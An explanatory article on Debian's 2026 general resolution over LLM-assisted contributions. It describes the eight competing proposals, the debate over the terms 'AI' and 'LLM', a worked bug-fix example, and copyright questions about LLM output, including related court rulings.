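# Arguments in Debian's 2026 debate over banning LLM-assisted contributions

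## What is Debian, and how did it come to vote on LLMs?

Debian is a free operating system built by volunteers. It combines the Linux kernel, the program that controls a computer's hardware, with tens of thousands of other programs, and people run it on machines ranging from servers to laptops. Several other systems, including Ubuntu, are based on Debian. Ian Murdock founded the project in 1993. No company owns it, and its full members, the Debian Developers, decide its most serious questions by vote. In August 2026 they voted on contributions written with the help of large language models (LLMs), programs that are trained on large amounts of text and can generate text and code.

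Debian has few voters for the size of its system. *General Resolution: LLM usage in Debian* (2026), the official record of the vote, gives the number of Developers as 1,045. In a discussion of the poll on Hacker News, a technology forum, a commenter quoted figures of 69,830 packages and nearly 1.5 billion lines of code for Debian 13, released in August 2025.

### How software gets into Debian

Most of that code comes from outside projects, such as the kernel or a web browser, which Debian's members call "upstream". Somebody who wants to bring an upstream program into Debian usually starts by filing a public notice called an "intent to package". The January 2026 index of Debian's development mailing list lists dozens of these notices, including ones for an audio watermarking tool and a Finnish holiday calendar.

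The volunteer then becomes the package's maintainer and adds files to the upstream source. These files contain the build instructions, list the other packages the program needs, log changes, and record the copyright holders and licence. Sometimes the maintainer also patches the program itself. The packaging is made for Debian, as are the project's own tools (such as lintian, which checks packages for mistakes), documentation, translations and websites. In the 2026 debate, Developers called all this "direct contribution" to distinguish it from upstream code, which Debian receives and passes on.

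A Debian Developer signs a finished package with a personal cryptographic key and uploads it. Some contributors who are not Developers may upload particular packages, and everyone else has to find a Developer willing to check the work and upload it for them. Debian therefore mainly vets people, before they become Developers. After that, they can make ordinary uploads without prior approval, although automated tests and users of the development version catch many faults before a stable release. The Developer Simon Richter (2026) wrote in a message to the project that Debian has only a few possible responses to a bad upload, "all of them heavy-handed".

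New packages are an exception, because a package that has never been in Debian waits in a queue called NEW until a reviewer has checked it. Holger Levsen (2025), in *every day, 10 packages make it through NEW*, counted 2,913 packages that had passed the queue by mid-November of that year. The reviewers then were the FTP masters, who also ran the archive. According to Debian's *ftpmaster handout* (2025), slides by the project leader Andreas Tille, each new package sat on a single machine in the United States until the FTP masters accepted it.

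At the start of 2026 a separate group, the DFSG, Licensing & New Packages Team, took over the reviewing. Its members check that Debian may legally distribute each package and that the package meets the project's licensing guidelines and technical policy. On their page, Debian's *DFSG NEW Queue*, they promise to cite a specific clause or rule for every rejection, and they ask maintainers to run a licence scanner before uploading instead of leaving that to the team. They also built a dashboard where anyone can follow a package's progress. The free-software news site LWN reported in *Debian DFSG Team announces new dashboard and queue processes* (2026) that Reinhard Tartler announced the dashboard for the team, with the immediate goal to "get the queue down".

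### The founding documents

Debian adopted the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG) in 1997 as part of its Social Contract with its users and the wider free software community. In this short public document, members promise to keep Debian entirely free, give their improvements back, hide no problems, and put users and free software first.

Under the Guidelines, a program is free if it comes with its source code and its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, without discriminating against any person or field of work. Free programs may enter main, the section of the archive that makes up Debian itself. Programs that are not free but that Debian may lawfully distribute can go into a separate section, non-free, which the project hosts but does not count as part of Debian.

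The Code of Conduct, which the members adopted in 2014, sets out how participants should treat one another on mailing lists, in bug reports and in the project's other forums. Moderators can act against people who break it.

In 2026 some members wanted to write LLM rules into these documents. The ban that opened the formal debate would have become a sixth clause of the Social Contract, and a rival text would have supplemented the Code of Conduct. A change to the Social Contract needs three votes in favour for every vote against, while the supplement to the Code of Conduct needed only a simple majority. In *Programming and GR 2026 002* (2026), a voter who blogged about the ballot at grep.be thought the Social Contract was probably the best place for a ban, if Debian wanted one, because a change to it is "on purpose" hard to reverse.

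### How a resolution reaches the ballot

A general resolution is a vote of all Debian Developers and the project's highest form of decision. Developers can use one to amend a founding document or to issue a position statement, which records the project's current view on a question but isn't binding in the way the Social Contract is.

Any Developer may propose one, and the proposal goes forward if enough others second it. The number required is half the square root of the number of Developers, or five, whichever is smaller. With 1,045 Developers, half the square root is about 16, so five seconders are enough. A discussion period follows, during which other Developers may add competing texts on the same subject, each with its own five seconders, and proposers may amend or withdraw their texts. The remaining texts then appear on one ballot together with "None of the above", and voters rank the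 options in order of preference.

Seconding a proposal helps put it on the ballot but doesn't commit a Developer to voting for it. Pierre-Elliott Bécue seconded Proposal A, the ban, and himself proposed Proposal D, which accepted LLM-assisted work under guidelines. According to Debian's record, Tille seconded both Proposal B, which allowed such work under conditions, and Proposal H, which urged members to avoid LLMs to protect the climate. Russ Allbery seconded three different proposals. The lists of seconders are therefore a poor guide to how people voted. They are also a poor guide to the result, since Proposal H had 17 seconders, more than any other proposal, and lost to one with 11.

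### From Gentoo's ban to Nussbaum's draft

Serious discussion of the subject began in May 2024, shortly after Gentoo, another volunteer-run Linux system, banned contributions made with AI tools over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. Tiago Bortoletto Vaz, a Debian Developer, raised Gentoo's policy on a project mailing list as a possible model and suggested that Debian might need a general resolution of its own. Vaz feared that AI-generated content was already harming Debian, according to an AI-written summary of the thread. Lucas Nussbaum (2026), the Developer who later posted the summary, warned that he had not checked it.

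Few participants in Debian's 2024 discussion wanted to copy Gentoo's ban, and the discussion didn't lead to a resolution. One participant doubted that Debian could settle the legal questions before the courts did, or even detect which upstream projects were using AI, and preferred to deal with licence violations when someone credibly reported them.

A year later, Developers took up the related question of how to treat AI models as software to package. Makers often release a model under a free licence but withhold the data and program used to train it. Mo Zhou proposed that Debian treat such models as failing the DFSG, which would have kept them out of main. The proposal left open whether they could go in non-free. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) on AI models shows that discussion opened on 21 April with eight seconders behind Zhou, who later withdrew the proposal before any vote. It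 concerned what software Debian may ship and would not have limited the tools contributors use. But it prompted calls for stricter rules, including a counter-proposal from Thorsten Glaser, which he would offer again in 2026.

By the beginning of 2026, Debian's mailing lists were again arguing over contributors' own use of AI. A January thread was titled "'AI' is fractally terrible and should be beyond our pale". Another, "DFSG-new-queue is AI-generated", began in mid-February. The source code of the new team's dashboard is called "dfsg-new-queue", so the thread was almost certainly about whether an LLM had written that tool. Glaser's message to the thread on 26 February refers to one dated 15 February.

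Late on 18 February, Nussbaum, who had led the project from 2013 to 2015, posted a draft resolution. In *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* he proposed that Debian accept work partly or wholly generated by an LLM, subject to seven conditions. These included requirements that contributors take responsibility for what they submit and disclose substantial use of AI tools. He borrowed much of the wording from the Linux Foundation, the Fedora distribution and the plotting library Matplotlib. He also disclosed that he had used AI tools to improve the draft, and that one of them had suggested the seventh condition, on keeping confidential material away from AI providers.

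Nussbaum explained the timing only by "recent discussions". The dates make it likely that he had the dashboard thread in mind, though he did not name it. A message he wrote on 3 March, which Richter quoted, also supports this reading. In it, he said his draft dealt with direct contributions "because that's what was attacked", and a dashboard that Debian members wrote for Debian is a direct contribution.

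The first replies were mostly about whether to vote at all. Harlan Lieberman-Berg called a resolution premature and feared that it would be "extremely divisive -- even schismatic". Nussbaum answered that Apache, Fedora, LLVM and other projects already had policies. He wrote that many people in Debian had tried AI tools and found them useful, but stayed quiet because a group of members "attacks people that admit using it". He wanted a middle ground that would let both camps keep working together. Bécue replied to Nussbaum in February 2026 that he was unsettled by the speed of the move, which gave contributors without a vote too little time to be heard. He also opened a slower discussion on another list that month, as Debian's index of that list (2026) shows. Stefano Zacchiroli agreed in February 2026 that it was too soon to vote. He also offered detailed corrections to the draft, and in July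 he seconded its successor.

The thread grew to 67 messages by 28 February, according to Debian's index of the voting list (2026). Glaser used it to resubmit his counter-proposal from the year before, and told defenders of AI that their responses were not welcome. Nussbaum had said at the start that he would collect comments for a couple of days and then formally submit the text, but he did not pursue it after the exchange in early March. Debian still had no policy when summer began.

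### The ban and its seven rivals

Matthias Geiger, an opponent of LLMs, brought the matter to a vote. On 22 July 2026 he and Jesse Rhodes submitted a resolution to ban LLM-assisted direct contributions, as Linuxiac's *Debian Developers Debate Ban on AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026) reported. Geiger listed Gentoo's policy among his sources, so the model that few had wanted in 2024 was now the starting point. Nussbaum responded two days later with a revised version of his February draft. The formal discussion had opened by then, on 23 July according to the official record or 24 July according to Linuxiac.

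Six more proposals followed these two. In Proposal C, Ian Jackson asked members to reject LLMs as far as practical. Bécue wrote Proposal D, and Marc Haber wrote Proposal E, which was neutral on the tools. In Proposal F, Tobias Frost advised caution and left the choice to contributors. In Proposal G, Gard Spreemann proposed keeping LLM output out of direct contributions but letting people consult the tools. Levsen, who had counted the NEW queue the previous autumn, wrote Proposal H.

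The project extended the discussion period to three weeks, ending on 13 August. Voting ran from 15 to 28 August. Proposal E won, so Debian neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI. It encourages contributors to disclose when they use it, but doesn't require them to.

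## What would each of the eight proposals have allowed and forbidden?

Proposals A (the ban), C (the call to reject LLMs) and G (the ban on LLM output) would have kept at least some LLM-written material out of Debian. The other five would have allowed it, with varying amounts of advice. A proposal's tone was a poor indication of its strictness, because most proposers put a long preamble about the technology before a few lines of rules. In Proposal H, the climate statement, Levsen wrote that LLM use is accelerating the destruction of the planet, but contributors could have kept using LLMs without breaking any rule in it.

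The table condenses the wording in Debian's official record of the vote.

| Proposal | Proposer | Legal form | LLM-written code and packaging | LLM-written messages and bug reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the ban | Matthias Geiger | Social Contract amendment | Forbidden | Not mentioned, apart from official communication |
| B, the conditional permission | Lucas Nussbaum | Position statement | Allowed on six conditions | Allowed on the same conditions |
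| C, the call to reject LLMs | Ian Jackson | Code of Conduct supplement | Discouraged; allowed with disclosure unless a maintainer refuses | Forbidden, with exceptions at moderators' discretion |
| D, the guidelines | Pierre-Elliott Bécue | No clause cited | Allowed under guidelines | Apparently allowed under the same guidelines |
| E, the neutral text | Marc Haber | Position statement | Allowed under existing rules | Allowed under existing rules |
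| F, the cautious text | Tobias Frost | Position statement | Discouraged but allowed; maintainers may refuse | Discouraged but allowed |
| G, the ban on LLM output | Gard Spreemann | No clause cited | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| H, the climate statement | Holger Levsen | Position statement | Discouraged but allowed | Discouraged but allowed |

Others have classified Jackson's Proposal C, the call to reject LLMs, differently. In *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, the Developer Raphaël Hertzog (2026) grouped it with the two bans. *Debian General Resolution*, a comparison made with AI whose maker warned of possible errors, lists it with the climate statement as only discouraging LLMs. Proposal C would have banned LLM-written messages but not LLM-written code, so both classifications are partly right.

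The proposals' legal forms also differ in how easily Debian could have changed its policy later. Geiger's ban would have become part of the Social Contract, so removing it would have required another 3:1 vote. Nussbaum and Haber wrote in their position statements that Debian's view may change without a further resolution. Frost and Levsen described theirs only as the "current position". Bécue and Spreemann didn't cite any constitutional power, so it is unclear from their texts whether Debian could have abandoned their policies without another vote.

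### What the three restrictive proposals would have banned

Geiger's ban would have added a sixth clause to the Social Contract, under which Debian would refuse direct contributions "written with the use or assistance of" LLMs or other generative AI tools. The clause lists packaging, Debian's own software, documentation and translations by Debian contributors, and official websites, followed by "etc." Geiger's preamble adds official communication from Debian to this list and exempts upstream code and AI-related software. The preamble would not have entered the Social Contract, so later readers would have had to decide how much of it to read into the "etc." Neither the clause nor the preamble lists ordinary emails or bug reports.

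Jackson divided Proposal C, the call to reject LLMs, into requests and requirements. He asked contributors to avoid LLMs in their Debian work, Debian's decision-makers to discourage them as far as practical, and everyone else to avoid them too, even outside Debian. These requests would not have been binding.

His requirements were narrower. People would have had to draft their own messages to other people, including bug reports, mailing-list posts, discussions on Salsa (Debian's code-hosting site) and posts on Planet Debian (a collection of contributors' blogs). They would also have had to disclose any use of LLMs for Debian work and respect a maintainer's refusal of such work. Moderators could have made narrow exceptions to the rule on messages, and violations would have counted as breaches of the Code of Conduct.

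Jackson's text would have been strict about correspondence and fairly lenient about packages, almost the reverse of Geiger's. The voter who blogged at grep.be similarly found it weaker than the ban in some places and stronger in others. A packager who disclosed the use of an LLM could still have uploaded LLM-written code wherever the maintainer accepted it, and Jackson himself considered a complete ban impractical for now. The Developer Aigars Mahinovs (2026) therefore overstated the restriction in *Optimistic take on AI* when he described the text as rejecting AI-assisted contributions through the Code of Conduct.

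The one operative sentence of Spreemann's Proposal G would have disallowed "the output of generative AI as direct contributions to Debian". The preamble counts packaging, project software, infrastructure, websites, documentation, translations and official communication as direct contributions, along with the messages, bug reports and patches that people send to Debian's bug tracker, Salsa and mailing lists.

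But Spreemann's proposal allowed contributors to use the same tools to explore, research, analyse or critique. He reasoned that contributors who only consult a model deal with its mistakes themselves, whereas those who submit its output pass much of that work on to other people. He reminded those who use the tools for these purposes that their contributions must still comply with the DFSG and the Social Contract.

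### What the five permissive proposals would have asked for

Nussbaum's Proposal B, the conditional permission, would have admitted work that an LLM wrote partly or entirely, on six conditions:

- The AI tool's terms should not restrict what Debian may do with the output.
- Contributors should verify that they have the right to submit any third-party material in it.
- They take full responsibility for the work, and should understand it and be prepared to justify it.
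- They should disclose substantial help from an AI tool.
- They should discuss bulk or autonomously generated submissions beforehand, and a human should oversee the process.
- They must not give confidential project information to AI tools that send data to untrusted providers.

Only the last condition contains the word "must", so the AI-assisted comparison overstates this proposal by listing disclosure as "required". Nussbaum's February draft had a seventh condition, under which people would label AI-generated text on mailing lists and in bug discussions as a courtesy. He merged it into the disclosure condition in the final version.

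Proposal D, Bécue's guidelines, was much the same as Nussbaum's proposal but shorter. The grep.be blogger could not see why Bécue and Nussbaum had not merged their texts. Mahinovs also considered the two equivalent, and thought Bécue had left out bulk changes because Debian's existing practice already covers them.

Nussbaum and Bécue differed on AI agents, programs that use an LLM to carry out tasks with little supervision. Nussbaum would have accepted autonomously generated contributions after prior discussion and under human oversight. Bécue wanted submitters to sign their contributions themselves, and to explicitly submit anything that would reach production, such as a package upload or a change to a main code branch. An agent could have written such a change but could not have submitted it unattended. Bécue trusted contributors to judge whether they needed to mark work in which an editor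 had merely completed a line for them.

Haber's Proposal E, the neutral text that won, is one of the longest on the ballot and would have changed the least. Under it, contributors should understand, review and test what an AI tool produces, and avoid material whose legal status they can't reasonably justify. They should not send confidential information to outside services without explicit authorisation, and should seek agreement before making changes that affect many packages. Haber presented these rules as Debian's ordinary standards applied to a new kind of tool. The proposal's tone is less neutral than its rules, because he also wrote that the tools can substantially improve contributors' productivity.

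Mahinovs summed up Haber's neutral text as "no action as such" and approved of it. Hertzog also thought it was close to the status quo, but ranked it below four other proposals because he thought it failed to acknowledge the concerns about AI. Haber did discuss the unsettled law, but not the climate or the conduct of AI companies. Because he made disclosure optional, his text would have given contributors fewer new duties than either of the proposals that explicitly accepted LLM-assisted work. The AI-assisted comparison places it at the permissive end of its scale, beyond both of them.

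Frost's cautious Proposal F and Levsen's climate statement have nearly identical central passages. In both, Debian encourages contributors to avoid AI where practical and to prefer human authorship, but leaves the decision to them and holds them responsible for the result. Unlike Levsen's text, Frost's also asks people to protect confidential information and confirms that maintainers can decline AI-assisted contributions.

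Most of the climate statement argues that LLM use damages the planet. Levsen condemned the use of LLMs but not the people who use them, and said he had written "just a position statement" because such use can be hard or impossible to detect. The statement is worded more angrily than the other text, but it would have given contributors slightly less to attend to.

Hertzog hoped that each maintainer or team could still refuse LLM-assisted work in their own packages if the project allowed it. Only Jackson and Frost included that option in their proposals. Haber's winning proposal doesn't mention it.

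### "AI" or "LLM"?

The proposers used different terms for the technology. Jackson and Levsen referred mainly to LLMs, Haber and Frost to generative AI, and Geiger to both. Developers had already argued over the terms in February, when Nussbaum posted his draft on "AI-assisted contributions".

In a reply on Debian's voting list, Russ Allbery called "AI" a marketing term with almost no meaning left. People had applied it to traditional programs written by hand and, in online philosophical discussions, to ecosystems and even the physical universe. Allbery argued that a lasting policy had to name the technology it covered, and that "LLM" had at least some defined meaning.

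Gunnar Wolf agreed that "AI" was too loose a term. He cited Debian's existing packages for playing chess and editing images, which contained the results of machine learning but had nothing to do with the dispute over LLM-written code. Nussbaum answered that his title already limited the subject to contributions. The withdrawn 2025 resolution had covered the separate question of whether Debian should ship models.

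Sean Whitton also preferred "LLM", but wanted the draft to distinguish between uses such as searching and analysing code, reviewing it, generating prototypes, making search-and-replace changes across a program, and writing production code. Other Developers could then have proposed allowing some uses and not others. Nussbaum didn't see how the distinction would help, since he thought the core issue was that tools generate content which then goes into Debian. He also liked "AI" because it covered the trained model, the service that runs it, and the agent on the contributor's machine.

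Whitton replied that somebody might accept using an LLM as a "fancy find-and-replace" and still object to code it generated. He admitted that Debian couldn't detect which way a contributor had used an LLM, but thought members should vote on what they believed was acceptable. He suggested the wording "LLMs and surrounding tooling" to cover the agents and services.

Mahinovs considered even the term "LLM" out of date. He wrote that a product such as Claude has an LLM at its core but combines it with other models and software, some of which aren't LLMs. He wanted Debian to look at the output, whatever technology produced it. But the outputs he listed, including patches, automated refactoring, tests, documentation and code reviews, are similar to Whitton's list of uses.

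Which side was right depends on the objection to LLMs. A bad patch takes the same time to review whatever kind of program wrote it, so concerns about quality or workload support Nussbaum and Mahinovs. But Whitton had pointed out that the sceptics object to how companies produce LLMs in particular, and to the effects of using them. A rule about output doesn't address those objections, because a model that only searches for bugs still uses electricity, and its makers still trained it on other people's work.

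Nussbaum mentioned that tools could also be divided by how free they are. At one extreme is a proprietary agent such as Claude Code, which connects to a commercial service running a closed model. At the other is an open-source agent combined with a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, both run without a commercial provider. He doubted that this distinction would help the resolution, and noted that no project he had looked at made it. None of the eight proposals made it either. The closest was the advice on confidential data from Nussbaum, Bécue, Haber and Frost, which covered outside AI services but not models running on the contributor's own computer. Mahinovs later wished that Nussbaum had added a preference for downloadable models.

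No one put Whitton's five uses on the ballot. Spreemann's proposal, which Whitton seconded, came closest by separating consultation from output. Spreemann was also the only proposer to set out what makes a tool generative AI. His criterion was that it produces output of a kind that humans ordinarily produce and consume. Like Mahinovs, he focused on the output rather than on how the tool works. Taken literally, his description also fits older translation programs that contain no LLM.

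### One bug fix under all eight texts

Suppose a Developer suspects a bug in the packaging of a program that someone else maintains for Debian. She asks an LLM to find the bug and write a patch, which she then edits. She writes a bug report in her own language, has an LLM translate it into English, and sends the report and the patch to Debian's bug tracker. Because the patch changes Debian's packaging, it is a direct contribution, and the exemptions for upstream code don't apply.

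If she had used the LLM only to find the bug and written the fix herself, at least seven of the proposals would have allowed it. Spreemann expressly protected this kind of research. Jackson, Frost and Levsen would have preferred her not to use the model, and Jackson would have required her to disclose even the search, since his rule covered any use of LLMs for Debian work. Geiger's ban is unclear here. One could argue that she wrote the patch with an LLM's "assistance", because she wouldn't have known what to fix without it, or that the model assisted only the search and not the writing. Geiger could have settled this in one line by adopting Whitton's separate category for searching code.

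Geiger's and Spreemann's proposals would both have forbidden her from submitting the model's patch unchanged. Jackson's would have allowed it with disclosure, unless the package's maintainer had banned LLM work. Nussbaum's and Bécue's would have expected her to understand the patch well enough to defend it, and to mark it as LLM-assisted. Haber's would not have required her to disclose the model, but would still have expected her to review and test the patch. Frost's and Levsen's would have discouraged the patch without forbidding it, although Frost confirmed that the maintainer could reject it.

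Her edits would have made little difference under seven of the texts. The patch would still have been LLM-assisted, so Geiger's ban and Jackson's disclosure requirement would still have applied. Haber even expected contributors to modify AI output where appropriate. Under Proposal G, the ban on LLM output, the edits could have determined whether the patch was allowed, but Spreemann didn't say how much of a patch a person must rewrite before it stops being the model's output.

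The extreme cases are fairly clear. If she corrected one typo in forty lines of model-written code, she would still be submitting the model's output. If she studied the model's patch, put it away and wrote her own, the proposal would probably allow it. The grep.be blogger also read the proposal as permitting people to reimplement an LLM's solution from scratch. For cases in between, Spreemann's reasons support either answer. He objected to contributors who leave checking to others, and a patch that she has thoroughly reworked and tested may not burden the maintainer any more than one she wrote alone. But he also wanted humans to create Debian, and a model would have chosen the patch's basic design.

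Spreemann named two existing policies as inspiration, and both deal with edited code more fully. One is the *AI Policy* of GCC, a widely used collection of compilers, which turn source code into programs a computer can run. GCC's maintainers decline "legally significant" contributions that include LLM-generated content or derive from it. Linuxiac's *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code* reports that this extends to code that a human later edited or rewrote. The blog post *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (lechynte.srht.site, 2026) puts the threshold for legal significance at roughly 15 lines. GCC would therefore probably decline her patch if it were forty lines long, however much she had edited it, but could accept it if it were five. Spreemann's text sets no minimum size.

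The other is the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy*, which covers the main code repository of the Rust programming language. *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026) announced that five of the project's teams had adopted it, and stressed that it was not an official stance on LLMs. Under this policy, code that an LLM originally created still counts as LLM-created however much a person edits it, but a contributor may ask a model for possible solutions, learn from them and then write something from scratch. The Developer's edited patch would therefore count as the model's work, while her own independent version would not.

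In another respect the Rust teams are more lenient than Spreemann. As an experiment, they allow LLM-created code if a reviewer agrees in advance to look at it, the contributor discloses its origin, and it meets conditions on quality, testing and risk. They also allow trivial changes, such as typo fixes that anybody would make in nearly the same way, if the contributor discloses them. Spreemann's proposal included neither exception. Read literally, it would have counted even search-and-replace changes as LLM output, though Whitton hardly regarded them as generated code.

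Some of the proposals would have treated the translated bug report differently from the patch. Geiger would have banned the patch, but his clause doesn't mention bug reports, so she could probably have sent the translation. Jackson's text would have allowed the patch with disclosure but required humans to draft the report without LLM assistance. She might object that she had drafted it herself and that the model only translated it. Moderators would have had to decide, and Jackson's text would have let them interpret the rule and make exceptions.

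Spreemann's proposal listed bug reports among the contributions that could not contain model output, with no exceptions. The model would have written the English sentences, even though the content was the reporter's. Mahinovs read both proposals as banning such translations, and the wording supports this more clearly in Spreemann's case. The reporter could have sent her report under the remaining five proposals. Nussbaum would have expected her to disclose substantial LLM help, and Bécue probably would have too, since his guidelines counted emails as contributions.

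Some Developers would have preferred her own English, mistakes included. Allbery, who later seconded Spreemann's proposal, wrote in the 2024 discussion of being happier to "puzzle out odd or less-than-fluent English" from a real person than to read text from ChatGPT. The Rust teams compromise by allowing machine translation if the writer discloses it. They discourage posting a translation without the original, because a reader who knows the language might be able to provide a better one.

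## Does LLM output meet Debian's copyright and licensing rules?

Geiger put copyright first among his reasons for the ban. In the rationale that Debian published with Proposal A, he argued that Debian requires clarity about the copyright and licence of whatever it accepts. In his view, LLM output lacks this clarity because nobody can be sure whether copyright covers it or whether the licences of the training data affect it. Debian refuses human work whose status is unclear, so he concluded that it should also refuse LLM output instead of making a "special exception" for it.

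The conclusion follows only if "clear" means the same thing in every step. Geiger wrote that the DFSG and Debian's policy manual demand "absolute clarity", but Debian holds human contributors to a lower standard. It refuses a program that has no licence, or one containing a file whose owner never allowed others to copy it. But when a volunteer sends a patch, Debian takes her word that she didn't copy it from, say, a former employer's code, unless somebody has a reason to doubt it. Members also disagree about whether copyright covers ordinary packaging. In early February 2026 one argued that it does, mainly because of the effort involved, and another replied that effort is irrelevant in American law. Geiger therefore needed to show that LLM output is more doubtful than human work, or doubtful in a way that matters more.

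He also combined separate doubts about whether anyone owns the copyright in LLM output, whether the output copies someone else's code, and whether an AI company's terms limit what people may do with it. Only some answers would keep a contribution out of Debian.

### Can anyone own the copyright in LLM output?

American law grants copyright only to human authors. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that copyright doesn't extend to purely AI-generated material, or to material over whose expression a person had too little control. In the Office's view, prompts alone did not give enough control with the tools then available. People who use AI to assist their own creative work keep their protection, and authors keep the copyright in what they wrote themselves, even if the finished work also contains AI-generated parts. Cases in between have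 to be judged individually.

By this reasoning, a maintainer who asked a model for a complete script and uploaded it unchanged would probably hold no copyright in it, while one who wrote the script and had a model correct a few lines would hold the copyright in nearly all of it.

The courts have so far left the rule in place. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with a machine as its author, and a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The case didn't settle how much a person must contribute, because Thaler said the machine had made the picture on its own.

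A case in Colorado, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, may go further. Jason Allen generated images with Midjourney, picked one and revised it in Photoshop. The U.S. Copyright Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that nobody can copyright the machine-made image. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, Allen objected that the Office expects AI users to control the result precisely, though photographers get copyright even when chance plays a part in the picture. The government answered that Allen's prompts were only ideas and that the system had made the expressive choices. The court had not ruled by late May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). Copyright protection in Europe also depends on human creativity, which the law firm E+H's overview, *AI & Copyright*, treats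 as relatively settled.

The rule matters to people who release code under the GNU General Public License (GPL), the licence of the Linux kernel and many other programs. The GPL lets anyone copy and change a program on condition that those who distribute it pass on the source code and the same freedoms. This condition works because copying would otherwise infringe the author's copyright. If nobody owns the copyright in a piece of code, anyone can copy it without permission, and the condition can't be enforced. A company could then copy the LLM-written parts of a GPL program into a closed-source product. It couldn't do the same with the human-written parts, although outsiders might struggle to tell the two apart.

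That would disappoint authors who chose the GPL to keep their code free, but it wouldn't break Debian's rules. Anyone may use, change and redistribute code that nobody owns, and the DFSG are meant to secure those freedoms. When Arian Ott warned that nobody can copyright AI-generated material in the European Union, another participant on Debian's mailing list compared such material to public-domain code, which a person may take and change. A packager who names herself as the copyright holder of a purely generated file may still be making a false claim, which Debian would publish in the package's copyright record.

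Geiger's uncertainty about ownership is therefore real but mostly harmless. A contributor who owns the copyright can release the work under a free licence, and if nobody owns it, Debian doesn't need a licence. A problem arises only if someone else owns the copyright and has not given permission.

### Does the output copy other people's code?

LLM makers train their models on code under many licences. Critics conclude that everything a model writes derives from its training data as a whole and, more narrowly, that a model sometimes reproduces a particular piece of somebody's code.

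In February, Jonathan Dowland explored the broad claim by imagining an LLM trained only on free software whose licences were compatible with GPL version 2 or later. Debian could then treat the model and its output as derived from that software, apply the same licence, and credit all the authors together. Dowland asked whether this would be acceptable, and whether it would be useful.

Christian Kastner, who later seconded both the conditional permission and the neutral text, doubted that all LLM output is a derivative work. In a reply on Debian's list, he argued that courts and legislators decide what counts as derivative, and that Debian has no standing to declare that all output is. He added that some output, such as a corrected spelling or a routine loop, couldn't reasonably count as derived from anyone's work. He also argued that an author who claims a share in a file has to show a meaningful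 relationship between it and their own work. If one person writes a file and another says it derives from theirs, a court compares the two, and Kastner saw no reason to proceed differently when an LLM wrote the file.

Dowland replied on the Debian list that the project was taking a position through its actions whether or not it waited for the courts. When somebody writes a new licence, Debian's members decide whether it is free without waiting for a judge. Dowland also argued that the LLM itself provides the relationship between input and output, since it is a very complex mapping from one to the other.

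Kastner told Debian's members that he would accept that LLM output is a derivative work if somebody could trace a particular output to a particular original. He acknowledged that models had memorised and reproduced protected work, but argued that a model is good at simple loops because it has gathered statistics on billions of them, with no single loop as the inspiration. In another message, he said that everything he has read influences how he designs a program, yet nobody would call the design a derivative of all of it unless he had copied one work in particular. Another participant on the list agreed, and described a programmer who takes a little from each of several examples seen years earlier.

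Kastner has the better argument against the broad claim that every output derives from every input. Dowland was right that Debian needn't wait for courts, but his comparison with licences is limited because Debian's reviewers can read a whole licence but can't see which training examples contributed to a patch. A rule based on the broad claim would also cover work in which no one could find a trace of the supposed original.

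The comparison with human programmers is weaker when copying does occur. A person who reproduces a long function from memory will often remember having seen it, but a contributor who accepts an LLM's suggestion may never have seen the original. She can therefore copy somebody's work in good faith and pass it on with the wrong licence. This is a reason to doubt LLM output more than human work, and it's the best support for Geiger's argument.

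Courts have said little directly about copied code. The closest ruling came on 16 September 2026, less than three weeks after Debian's vote closed. Programmers had sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, LLM coding tools trained on millions of GitHub projects. They alleged that the tools reproduced their code without attribution, and relied on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing or altering copyright management information, such as an author's name or a licence notice.

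In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), a federal appeals court ruled on programmers' claim that the tools stripped notices from copies of existing works. Judge Eric Miller's opinion for the court let them bring the claim because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, but rejected it because, on their own account, the tools created new works that had never contained those notices.

The ruling favours people who use coding tools, but it doesn't establish that the tools' output is free of other people's copyright. It concerned attribution under one section of the law. Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the result in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* but called the section a "narrow provision". The judges also refused to consider a second theory, about the tools' input, because the programmers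 had forfeited it. The appeal dealt with only part of the lawsuit. According to National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*, the trial judge had earlier let the programmers continue with their claim that the companies breached open-source licences.

On 31 July 2026, however, the Munich District Court ruled largely for GEMA, a society that collects royalties for composers, against the song generator Suno. According to Conventus Law, the judges treated training on six compositions, memorising them in the model and reproducing them in the output as separate infringements. They applied American law to the training, which took place in the United States, and rejected the fair use defence. An American judge had accepted that defence in a case against Meta over training on authors' work. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports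 that the authors asked for permission to appeal and pointed to conflicting decisions on the question.

The dispute over training affects Debian less than it might seem, because a Developer who submits an LLM-written patch gives Debian the patch and not the model. If the patch contains somebody else's function, a ruling that the training was lawful wouldn't give Debian permission to distribute that function. A ruling against the training also wouldn't automatically make an original patch infringing. E+H's lawyers make a similar distinction internationally and consider output more exposed to liability than training, particularly where it recognisably reproduces protected work. The objection that training on other people's work without asking is wrong, even if legal, is a separate ethical one.

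How much this risk should worry Debian depends on how often coding tools reproduce protected code in ordinary use. Kastner admitted that it happens but gave no rate. In the American case, GitHub argued that the programmers, in trying to prove standing, had found no matching suggestions in ordinary use of Copilot. As the defendant, GitHub had an interest in saying so, and tests by one set of plaintiffs can't show how often other people's code appears. The judges found the risk plausible, but at that stage they were assessing the programmers' allegations and did not measure how often copying occurs.

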